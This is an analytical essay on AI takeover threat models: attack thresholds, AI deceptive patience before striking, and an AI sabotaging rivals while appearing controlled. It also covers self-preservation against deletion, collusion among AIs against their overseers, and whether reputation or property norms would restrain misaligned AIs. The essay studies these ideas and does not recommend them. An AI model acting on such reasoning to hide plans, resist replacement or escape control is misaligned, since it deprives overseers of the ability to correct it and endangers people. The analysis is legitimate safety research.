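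A country that defaults on its lenders still depends on a bank to return its deposit and on an insurer to pay its claims. If banks turned away defaulters or handed their deposits to the lenders, default would be expensive again. The country has reached a final round only with its lenders. An AI would have to guard its own stores and repair its own machines to reach a final round with everybody.

An AI might be able to defeat everyone well before it could do without human labor. While it still needed people to mine metals and maintain chip factories, they could refuse to work or work badly. A patient AI would then have Thompson's reason to leave them part of what they produced, but if it ruled the world, it could put them to work building their replacements.

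A singleton might also face rebellion from within. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that would help rebels. It would also have a reason to keep its parts and subordinates content, but this would help humans only if they could rebel.

### When the AI might lose

The argument so far applies to an AI that knows it would win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. (Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.) Shulman argues that a lower chance of winning reduces the danger in two ways, because such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. Its choice also depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful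 and failed aggression.

Let p be the AI's chance of victory and U(x) the value it places on having a share x of all resources. It attacks if

p · U(victory) + (1 − p) · U(defeat) > U(peace).

Suppose peace gives the AI a 20% share, victory gives it everything and defeat leaves it nothing. A risk-neutral AI, which values resources in direct proportion to their amount, attacks if its chance of success is above 20%. If the AI's utility is instead the square root of its share, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the threshold rises to √0.2, or about 45%. The table shows how other changes to the example affect both thresholds.

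| Change to the example | Risk-neutral AI attacks above | Square-root AI attacks above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 45% |
| Peace gives the AI 40% | 40% | 63% |
| Peace gives the AI 1% | 1% | 10% |
| War destroys a fifth of everything | 25% | 50% |
| A defeated AI keeps 5% | 16% | 29% |
| The AI has a 50% chance of losing its share even in peace | 10% | 22% |

An AI is less willing to fight if it gets a larger share in peacetime, and more willing if it would be treated leniently after losing. Insecurity in peacetime halves both thresholds, so an AI that expects its developer to delete or replace it may fight at odds that a secure AI would refuse.

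If people cannot build AIs that are reliably safe, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from peace and from victory. If an AI had no use for more than 1% of all resources, and peace reliably gave it that much, even a high chance of victory would give it no reason to fight. Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips suggests that such limited demands might be hard to specify, because an AI with a modest goal might still want unlimited resources to make sure it had achieved it.

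We don't know how AIs would feel about risk, and intuitions from human politics may mislead. One commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that the United States just after the Second World War would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible might accept. In the example above, a risk-neutral AI would refuse such a gamble only if peace gave it at least half of everything, while the square-root AI would refuse if peace gave it at least a quarter.

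This kind of caution fades as the AI grows stronger. At a 99% chance of victory, even the square-root AI attacks unless peace gives it about 98% of everything. If its chance of victory is 50% today but will be 95% in five years, it usually does better to wait and collect its peaceful share in the meantime, so people would see five years of good behavior from an AI that was planning to attack.

Rivals can make an AI act sooner, even though the need to consider their responses is supposed to restrain it. Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely it is that the other moves first, so each has reason to act when its overall chance of success is best, even if that chance is slim. Sotala adds that an AI might turn on its creators to gain enough freedom to defend itself against stronger AIs, without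 trying to take over the world.

None of these attacks requires a final round. An AI could have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, meaning enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society, and still lose. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause ten million or more deaths.

### Could one AI outweigh everyone else?

A decisive advantage is hard to achieve because the comparison is with everyone else combined. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the abilities that Bostrom thinks could matter most: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. He calls such an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI that was very good at AI research might use that skill to acquire the others.

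Sotala thinks an AI might not need to be superhuman at everything. Being good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or persuasion could be enough, depending on how strong the world's defenses were. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that our ancestors' brains grew much larger before humans appeared, without a corresponding gain in power. Bostrom compares the relation between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

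The comments on *Superintelligence 7* discuss an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. That budget is now out of date. A project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same size.

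Another commenter objects that an AI would not need to match the whole economy. It could target a small but important part, such as the armed forces, or steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano replies that stealing works only if the AI is better at it than everyone else. He thinks a very productive company is more likely to lose its assets to government confiscation than to rob the world without serious consequences. But he accepts that a very fast and surprising change could produce a decisive advantage. For example, if research ability suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

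Daniel Kokotajlo, also commenting there, thinks an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI secretly manipulating them or advising one side, much as the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru fought alongside local rebels. He considers it a mistake to picture one AI fighting all of humanity. With human allies, the AI would need much less strength at the start. But Hobbes's objection would apply again, because the AI would depend on those allies until late in the war and would have to hide what it planned to do with them afterwards.

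In late 2026 no developer had a lead on the scale of Christiano's example. The strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese and were some months behind.

AI-driven research might widen the gap between developers, but fast progress alone does not make a lead grow. If two developers both double their efficiency every three months and one is three months behind, the leader stays twice as efficient. The ratio grows only if the leader's better AI speeds up the leader's own progress before the follower catches up. If the leader's doubling time fell to six weeks for half a year while the follower's stayed at three months, the leader would become eight times as efficient. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly ideas leak and how much computing power each side has. Any lead would at first belong to the company,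 so an AI would have to escape the company's control or come to control the company to have a decisive advantage of its own.

### Could it know that it had won?

An AI that had a decisive advantage might not be sure of it. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* suggests that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another answers that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. They disagreed even though they were writing almost seventy years later and knew the history of both countries. An AI would have to decide beforehand, without being able to rehearse a war against everyone at once, and its rivals would have good reason to hide their strongest models and any sabotage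 they had prepared.

Bostrom concedes that a superintelligence's uncertainty about whether other powerful ones exist could be an important qualification to his argument. He writes that this uncertainty complicates its reasoning in ways that we do not fully understand. He adds that it might also suspect it was living in a simulation.

But an AI that is unsure of winning will still attack if its chance of winning is above its threshold. If it is 90% sure of winning and defeat leaves it with nothing, a risk-neutral AI attacks unless peace gives it at least 90% of everything, and the square-root AI attacks unless peace gives it at least 81%. The risk of losing deters it more if defeat would be worse than nothing, for instance because the victors would build an AI with opposite goals. If a risk-neutral AI considered that outcome as bad as total victory is good, its threshold in the original example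 would rise from 20% to 60%.

An AI could also learn how strong its opponents were without fighting them if it already ran their power grids and read their plans. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over more and more functions to AIs because it is profitable, until the AIs make all the decisions. In another, an AI that advises a company on strategy is officially under control but secretly sabotages rival AI projects, while the company prospers by following its advice.

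## Would other AIs hold a betrayal of humans against the betrayer?

Until an AI has a decisive advantage, it has to consider how peer AIs will respond to its actions. Their response could protect people who can no longer retaliate. If other AIs refused to deal with an AI that had robbed humans, that AI's loss in each later round, L, would stay above zero.

But other AIs that are indifferent to humans would care about a betrayal of humans only if it changed what they expected to happen to themselves.

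### What a betrayal tells the onlookers

Suppose 1,000 AIs look alike to their peers. Of these, 100 would betray a peer, and all 100 would also betray humans. A peer dealing with one of the 1,000 therefore starts with a 10% estimate that that AI would betray it.

If 100 of 1,000 AIs would betray both humans and peers, a peer that sees one of the 1,000 betray humans starts from a 10% estimate that it would betray peers too. How much the betrayal should raise that estimate depends on how many of the other 900, which wouldn't betray peers, would also have betrayed humans. If 95% of them would have, that makes 855 AIs, and the estimate rises only to 100/955, or about 10.5%. If 20% would have, that makes 180, and the estimate rises to 100/280, or about 36%.

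If peers raise their estimate of how likely the betrayer is to betray them, this hurts the betrayer only if they then treat it differently. With the textbook payoffs, a peer gets 3 from an honest deal and 1 from not cooperating, a gain of 2. If p is the peer's estimate of the probability that the other side will betray it, and X is what it would lose from being betrayed compared with not cooperating, it should deal if 2(1 − p) > Xp.

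| Share of the other 900 that would betray humans | Peers' estimate p after the betrayal | Peers still deal if X is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 18 |
| 95% | 10.5% | 17.1 |
| 50% | 18% | 9 |
| 20% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 69% | 0.9 |

In the textbook game X is 1, so peers would keep dealing with the betrayer in every case except the last. Powerful AIs might have far more at risk. If X were 8, peers would keep dealing at a share of 50% and stop at 20%. For each partner lost, the betrayer would lose 2 per round, or 198 in total if δ is 0.99. But if X were above 18, peers would have refused to deal even before the betrayal. So when the share is 95%, the betrayal changes a peer's decision only if X is between 17.1 and 18.

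Sparing humans is also evidence of whether an AI is dangerous. Every dangerous AI in the example betrays humans, so an AI that had the chance and left them alone would prove itself safe. This seems to give all AIs, including dangerous ones, a strong incentive to spare humans. If dangerous AIs did so as often as safe ones, peers would learn nothing from whether an AI betrayed humans or spared them. Restraint is convincing only if a dangerous AI gives up more by it than a safe one does.

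### The man and his hen

Yudkowsky and Soares think that other AIs would learn very little about an AI from its betrayal of humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on If Anyone Builds It, they compare an AI that takes human property to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who saw him would conclude that he was a thief. Two AIs could likewise agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not resist them much.

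The comparison works because we all know people who eat eggs and don't rob their neighbors. We would think differently of a man who tortured his hen, because few decent people do that. Peers watching the first AI to betray humans would have no such experience, so they would have to estimate how many trustworthy AIs would have done the same. Each peer could start with itself. If it would gladly have robbed humans but has no wish to rob other AIs, it knows that at least one AI would betray humans but not other AIs.

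This supports Yudkowsky and Soares if most AIs are indifferent to humans. A betrayal would stand out more if many AIs cared about people or had learned a habit of dealing honestly with them in training. Reputation would therefore protect humans best when most AIs would have treated them well anyway.

A group can also punish betrayal without drawing conclusions about anyone's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes a rule, proposed by Sugden in 1986, under which players cooperate with innocent partners and betray guilty ones. A player becomes guilty by betraying an innocent partner. If others follow the rule and the future matters enough, each player does best by following it too. But the players must also agree on who counts as a partner. AIs could count humans, so that robbing a human would make an AI guilty, or they could exclude us, as we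 exclude hens. Either version could keep AIs from betraying each other, though the fear of being excluded next might lead them to include humans.

### Why peers might learn more

A man who takes eggs from his hen has made her no promise, but an AI might gain its power by making explicit promises to humans, in the same words that it uses with other AIs. Some AIs that would take unprotected property might still keep their word, so peers should learn more from a broken promise than from a theft. If 95% of the 900 safe AIs would take human property but only 50% would break a promise to get it, breaking a promise raises the estimated chance that an AI is unsafe to 18%, compared with 10.5% for taking property.

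In reply, If Anyone Builds It suggests that used-car dealers who cheat ignorant buyers may still be honest with mechanics, so a mechanic who is sure he can spot a bad car need not worry when he hears that they have cheated someone else. An AI might similarly keep its promises only to those who can check them. Reputation also does less to restrain those who already have a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans had "no spotless reputation to lose".

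Peers would also have to guess whether the betrayer would exploit only humans or anyone who can't retaliate. A peer that stays strong enough to retaliate is safe in both cases, but one that later falls behind is safe only in the first.

For example, a peer might start with a 40% estimate that the AI would never exploit the weak, 30% that it would exploit only humans and 30% that it would exploit anyone weak. The betrayal rules out the first possibility, so the peer's estimate that the AI would exploit anyone weak rises to 50%. If the peer has a 20% chance of becoming weak, its risk of being exploited rises from 6% to 10%. If it has an 80% chance, the risk rises from 24% to 40%. But if everyone had already assumed that no AI would spare humans, the betrayal would not change the probabilities of the other two possibilities.

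Assadi thinks there may be many kinds of AI with different levels of skill at coordinating. This would make it harder for the most skilled to band together against everyone else, because it would be unclear who belonged to the group. It would also leave more AIs unsure whether the betrayer would cooperate with them or betray them too.

The other AIs with the most to fear from the betrayer are those that expect to grow weaker, and they have reason to act while they still can. Their response might not help humans. They could refuse to deal with the betrayer, but they could also try to stay strong by seizing human resources themselves.

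### Programs that read each other

AIs need reputations only if they have to judge each other by past conduct. If one AI could look inside a second and see how it would treat other AIs, the second AI's record with humans would add no useful information.

Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits Tennenholtz with the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays everyone else. Two copies cooperate even in a single round with no future, because a player who submitted a different program would be betrayed. But adding even a harmless comment to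 one copy's code makes the other betray it.

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so the other program's code doesn't have to match its own exactly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to explain why two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. The theorem applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

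Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. So a proof of P would make P true. The formal system can prove this from the programs' code, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate. As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can get FairBot to cooperate and then betray it.

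The original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so it might never stop. The 2016 paper describes a version that stops at a set length, and two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

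Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was too generous because it cooperates even with programs that always cooperate. So they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would betray one that always betrays before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but exploits programs that always cooperate. Other PrudentBots can read this in its code and still cooperate with it.

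This is a mathematical version of the man and his hen. Humans who had already handed power to an AI would be in much the same position as the unconditional cooperator, because the AI would keep that power whatever it did to them.

### Joint successors and mergers

Two AIs that could not read each other's minds might still be able to build a third that both trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the two AIs could supervise its construction together and hand it power in small steps, so that neither would lose much if something went wrong early. They compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, though a child is a much less reliable delegate. They argue that humans couldn't do the same with an AI because we couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us.

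They also suggest that AIs might merge their minds to avoid costly competition. AIs that had merged would no longer need reputations with each other. If every AI that mattered merged, no peers would be left to hold a betrayal of humans against the merged AI.

Assadi, who calls such jointly built AIs "treaty bots", finds the idea intriguing but doubts it would solve every problem. One party could hide a back door, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design properly. The weaker of two unequal AIs would then face a milder form of the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe for humans.

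### How well can AIs read each other?

Assadi also doubts that AIs could make perfectly credible commitments by sharing their code. He writes that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. He thinks sharing weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves, might help, but he does not expect it to remove every barrier. He argues that AIs will still have reason to respect property as long as they have to predict each other's behavior from past actions.

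Work from 2025 and 2026 supports his view of current AIs. According to Levine, even the engineers who design them can often understand their thinking only by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on such text to learn how the agents had planned the attack. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes them very difficult for humans to monitor.

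AIs are much better at reading ordinary code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% when they had also scrambled every other name. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. All the programs were far simpler than a neural network, and a 12% error rate would worry an AI that could lose everything by trusting the wrong peer.

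In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten matches against each other. From the second match on, each agent could first see the code its opponent had used in the previous match. Their programs analyzed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon found that simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat worked well, and they largely stopped writing programs that read code. They came to rely on past behavior even though they had full access to each other's code. This fits Assadi's view, although the game was so simple that they had little reason to do anything more elaborate. Agents told to use deception where it helped also wrote some programs mainly to mislead the opponent.

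An AI might make up for its own opacity by letting a short, readable program control whatever a deal concerned. Its peers would then need to understand the program instead of the AI, but they would also need to be sure that the AI could not replace the program. Kimi K2's agents, for example, could rewrite their programs after every match.

Formal proof has a similar limitation. In response to people who hope to make AI safe with a theorem prover, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody knows of a theorem that could be proved about an AI acting in an unknown environment and would also guarantee good results for everyone. Peer AIs would need only a narrower guarantee about how another AI would treat them, but it would still have to hold in a world they could not fully predict.

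This opacity comes from how developers train AIs today, and it may not last. Levine hopes that mathematicians will help design training methods that produce more legible AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs might redesign themselves so that others could read them, because being able to guarantee deals would be worth a lot of effort. But as Assadi notes, parties to a bargain may be unable to prove their strength without giving up a strategic advantage, and an AI that let rivals read its mind would also show them its weaknesses. Assadi's reply is therefore convincing for AIs much like today's, but less so for AIs that have had a long time to redesign themselves.

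### What inspection would reveal

If peers could read an AI's mind, they could also see what it would do to them in a final round. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher Gauthier (1986) considered agents that can partly see each other's intentions. He compared straightforward maximizers, which always do whatever benefits them most, with constrained maximizers, which keep fair agreements with others like themselves even when cheating would benefit them more. Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers do better if there are enough of them and they can recognize each other and spot impostors reasonably well.

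The textbook payoffs show how good they need to be. Say that half of all agents are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability a. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, it falls for the deception and cooperates with probability e. In every other case both sides betray and get 1. The average payoffs are then

constrained maximizer: 1 + a − e/2

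straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2e.

Constrained maximizers do better if they recognize each other more than 2.5 times as often as impostors fool them. If impostors fool them 20% of the time, they must recognize each other more than half the time. If only a tenth of all agents are constrained maximizers, they must recognize each other more than 6.5 times as often as impostors fool them, which is impossible when impostors fool them 20% of the time.

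Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports Gauthier's reply to the suggestion that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat when it pays. Gauthier replies that people are too translucent for this, because they cannot always hide their intentions while negotiating. If AIs were at least as translucent to each other, an AI that planned to betray its peers once it no longer needed them would risk discovery long before then. The peers could refuse to help it, or attack it while it was still weak, so having no later rounds would not protect it.

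Humans might benefit indirectly, since other AIs would have good reason to stop an AI that betrays humans from gaining a decisive advantage. But an AI could satisfy the other AIs by being trustworthy only toward them. Gauthier's constrained maximizer accepts limits only when it benefits from others accepting them too, so it has no reason to spare people who have nothing to offer. Levine warns that AIs that can read each other may collude against the humans they work for, in ways that humans can neither match nor detect.

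Inspection shows only what an AI is like at the time. Parfit objects that someone who could break a promise secretly and swiftly would do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break it. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, makes a similar point about a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves second. Once the first player has cooperated, the second player has nothing more to gain from being disposed to cooperate, and so has reason to abandon that disposition.

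An AI that can rewrite itself could do this far more easily than a person. Its peers would foresee this and might insist that it have a disposition it could not remove, or that they keep access to its code. But an AI that gained a decisive advantage could cut off that access. And if it might one day far surpass its peers, they might be no better able than humans to check what it would do then.

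## Would AIs protect human property to keep their own secure?

An AI might defend human property without caring about humans, because it owns property too. If strong AIs rob the weak once, they may do it again, and any AI might one day be among the weak. The precedent argument is that fear of being next would stop AIs from expropriating humans (taking their property without consent or compensation). If the argument is right, an AI could lose a great deal by robbing people even if they could neither retaliate nor offer it anything.

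### Short people, tall people and robots

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a world in which people could copy human minds into computers, and asked how everyone else could keep the peace with these copies, which he called uploads. He considered why short people don't revolt and kill all the tall people. They have close friends who are tall, and they would have to worry that blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or between slaves and their masters. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

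In 2009 Hanson, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, extended this reasoning to robots. Nearly everyone could agree to rob some small group, such as retirees, who no longer work. They hold back partly because the robbery is hard to organize and worth the effort only if the victims are rich enough, and partly because the first robbery makes the next one easier to organize, so each robber has more reason to fear being robbed later. Hanson concluded that if robots gained power gradually and under our law, they would have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate everyone over 100.

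The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks, because most people are fond of some retirees and expect to retire themselves. An AI that is indifferent to humans would lack that fondness, and it would expect to end up in a similar position only if it thought it would become obsolete.

Fear that its own property will be taken next explains why an AI would want a rule against expropriation, but not why it would obey one. One AI among thousands might think that the expropriation will succeed or fail whatever it does, so it may as well take a share.

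Law can close this gap because the members of a large group in effect promise in advance to side with anyone whom a stronger party tries to dominate. An AI that attacked a weak member would then face the whole group. To overturn the rule, conspirators would have to win over members who together hold most of the power before anyone raised the alarm, and each member they approached could avoid punishment by reporting them. The protection depends on how many powerful agents would have to change sides together, and hardly at all on the victims' own strength. For example, three AIs that held half the world's power could conspire far more easily than a million AIs that together held the same amount.

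### Protection without trade

Assadi applies the precedent argument to a world in which human labor is worthless. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because seizing it would make everyone else's property less secure, so people would work and invest less. He told AXRP that an AI in no danger itself could also suffer if the parties it employs or trades with no longer felt safe.

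On this view the security of property is a focal point, a rule that many agents settle on because each expects the others to do so. Robbing humans would weaken the rule even if they lived entirely on income from land and shares. But Alaskans also produce things, would put up a fight and are much like other Americans. Assadi's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that none of this would be true of idle humans among far more capable AIs.

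The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make another case for AI property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), one that depends on humans having something to sell. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. A peace treaty would not help, because no court would survive to enforce it. But if AIs could own property and make enforceable contracts, they and humans could repeatedly make small trades worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned more than the 5,000 from an attack.

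Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before cooperation beats attack. That is too optimistic, because discounting caps the total payoff from cooperation at 3/(1 − δ), however long trade lasts. At δ = 0.99, the cap is 300. Cooperation beats attack only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties trade daily, an AI meets that condition when it values next year at least about 80% as much as this year. If they trade once a year, it has to value next year more than 99.94% as much.

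The trade must also continue. An AI that is better than humans at everything might still hire them if their work saved its scarcest resource. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't run on chips. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply, because people use energy too. Humans could also sell land and other resources, but only until they had sold everything AIs wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once humans have nothing left to offer. Salib told Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that if both sides could foresee that useful trade would soon end, backward induction would bring the conflict forward to today.

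The precedent argument is supposed to work even if an AI had no use for humans. The AI might still need other AIs to respect its property, so L, what a betrayer loses in each later round, could stay above zero.

### How much fear would be enough?

The strength of this deterrent depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs consider taking everything from humans and dividing it in proportion to what each AI already has. An AI with holdings worth 1 would then have 1/(1 − h). Let d be the added chance that it later loses everything because the robbery set a precedent. If it was otherwise safe, its expected holdings after joining in are

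(1 − d)/(1 − h).

This is less than 1 whenever the added danger, d, exceeds the human share, h, in which case a risk-neutral AI loses by joining in. The table also shows an AI whose utility is the square root of its wealth, and a risk-neutral AI that would lose only half its property if others turned on it.

| Human share h | Growth in each AI's holdings | Risk-neutral AI loses if d is above | Square-root AI loses if d is above | Risk-neutral AI that would lose only half loses if d is above |
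|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 29% | no chance is enough |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

When humans own half of everything, an AI would hold back only if it saw a better-than-even chance of ruin. When they own a thousandth, a chance slightly above one in a thousand is enough. The precedent argument gets stronger as humans become relatively poorer, provided that the chance of ruin, d, does not shrink as fast as the human share, h.

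Assadi expects the human share to fall in any case, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them. This need not make people poor, since a thousandth of an economy 10,000 times as large as today's would be worth ten times today's whole economy.

We can estimate d by multiplying the chance that the AI will ever be unable to defend itself by how much robbing humans would raise the chance that others rob it then. Suppose the AI estimates the first chance at 30%, and robbing humans would raise the second from 5% to 25%. Then d is 30% of 20 percentage points, or 6%, which is enough to protect a human share of 5% but not one of 50%. If the robbery would raise the second chance only from 5% to 6%, d is 0.3%, which is enough to protect a share of 0.1% but not one of 5%.

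The example may understate how safe humans are, because it leaves out the losses the robbery would cause. People might sabotage machines, and frightened AIs might stop investing. If humans own 0.1% of all wealth and the upheaval destroys more than that, the AIs lose on average even if none of them fears being next. This is Hanson's point that the victims must own enough to make the effort worthwhile.

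In other ways, the example overstates how safe humans are. A small group of AIs might seize human property and keep all of it. If AIs that own 10% of all wealth seized the 5% that humans own, their holdings would grow by half, and the risk needed to deter them would rise from 5% to 33%. However, they would have to avoid being stopped or punished by the owners of the other 85%.

The example also assumes that the robbery happens only if this AI joins in, which is why the precedent argument needs some way to punish those who take part. It treats distant and immediate losses as equally bad, although an impatient AI would care less about distant ones. And AIs might have reasons to attack humans that are unrelated to wealth. Filan suggested to Assadi on AXRP that early AIs would mainly want to stop humans from interfering with them or building rival AIs. In that case, people would not be safe just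 because they held a small share of the wealth.

### Would the robbery stop at humans?

Killing tall people frightens blond people because the killers have no obvious reason to stop at height. A rule that only AIs can own property might be much more stable. If every AI expected the others to respect it, robbing humans would put no AI in danger, and d would be close to zero.

People already limit property rights to other people in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos. People's own property did not become less secure as a result.

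Assadi answers, crediting Katja Grace, that the main reason we don't trade with animals such as ants is that we can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us if they understood the offer. Humans and AIs can communicate, so AIs could include us in their rules. But this shows only that they could, and once human labor is worthless, AIs need some other reason to include us.

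On AXRP, Filan challenged Assadi on this point, saying that humans kill pigs without worrying that AIs might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about it, whereas AIs will know that later AIs are coming. Filan observed that people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about it, yet most of them are not vegetarians. They may doubt that their diet will affect how any AI behaves, and an AI could likewise doubt that its treatment of humans will affect how later AIs behave.

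A more promising reply is that the line between humans and AIs could blur. Assadi notes that the world could divide along countless natural lines and that most never lead to war. Some future conflicts might set one mixed group of humans and AIs against another. Hanson adds that a well-integrated group would hear early of a plan to rob it. It could then retaliate against the planners, suggest other victims or resist. Destroying the group would also disrupt its many dealings with everyone else.

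Even if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, human property would be easier to single out than this suggests, because a thief could search the share register for human names. Integration would protect people better if robbing them also hurt AIs, for instance because AIs had lent them money or held property jointly with them. Uploads and people with computer implants would also make it harder to say who counts as human, and a wide variety of AIs would make it harder to write a rule protecting "AIs", since the rule would have to specify which ones.

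Under present law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, a company that owns an AI can take whatever the AI earns and can delete it, and the AI cannot enforce a contract. Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would give them an obvious reason to band together against humans, as slavery gave slaves a reason to band together against free people. Separate property laws for humans and AIs would have a similar drawback, because AIs could abolish the humans' system without affecting their own.

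### AIs that no longer need property

Property law saves people from fighting or negotiating over who may use what. AIs that coordinated perfectly could settle such questions directly and would lose nothing if property became insecure. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate that well, for much the same reasons he doubts they will be able to read each other's minds.

AIs might not need perfect coordination to do without a system that humans can understand. They might only need to coordinate much better than humans do. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organized than a man who sells ice cream on the beach, yet it doesn't seize his stock. The comparison shows that very unequal parties can live under one law. But courts and police that Amazon doesn't control protect the ice cream seller. If AIs ran the courts, the most sophisticated parties would also enforce the law.

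On AXRP, Filan suggested that AIs might make a leap as large as the one from animal signals to human language, for example by running accurate simulations of each other before making a deal. Assadi answered that such a leap may never come, that AIs left behind by it would fear for their own property, and that humans might be able to upgrade themselves to keep up. The second point is the most relevant to the precedent argument, but the AIs' fear protects humans only if the AIs left behind are strong enough to matter.

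Copying is a more familiar way the same problem could arise. Salib and Goldstein warn that property and contract rights might no longer promote human safety if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, so they would not give AIs a right to reproduce. A million copies that always acted together would count as one agent in the precedent argument, and none would need to fear the others.

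### Force and fine print

A common objection is that property rests on force. A land title is an entry in a government database that protects the owner only while someone powerful enforces it. If AIs become the most powerful agents, the objection goes, human titles will offer no protection.

The objection's premise is true, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Alaskans keep their property even though the other 49 states are stronger, because those who could take it have reasons not to. In the same way, AIs might use force to protect human property titles. The objection succeeds only if AIs can protect each other's titles without protecting human ones, which again depends on how clearly AIs can be distinguished from humans.

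In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold almost all the real power, even though nobody could say exactly how it would happen. The analogy is persuasive for a world in which humans still own most things, and the example above also suggests that the precedent argument is weak there. People would be less tempted to evict mice that owned only a shed, but the mice would keep it only if evicting them left some person worse off or made people worry about their own homes.

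AIs might also take human property without breaking any rule. They could persuade people to sell their shares cheaply, or to sign contracts that no human could understand. Every transfer would be legal, so no AI would have reason to fear that its own property was less secure.

Human law protects people from some bargains by punishing fraud and letting children out of many contracts. AIs that expected to deal with cleverer AIs might want similar protection. But they would probably design it around their own abilities, and a contract that a weak AI could understand might still baffle every human.

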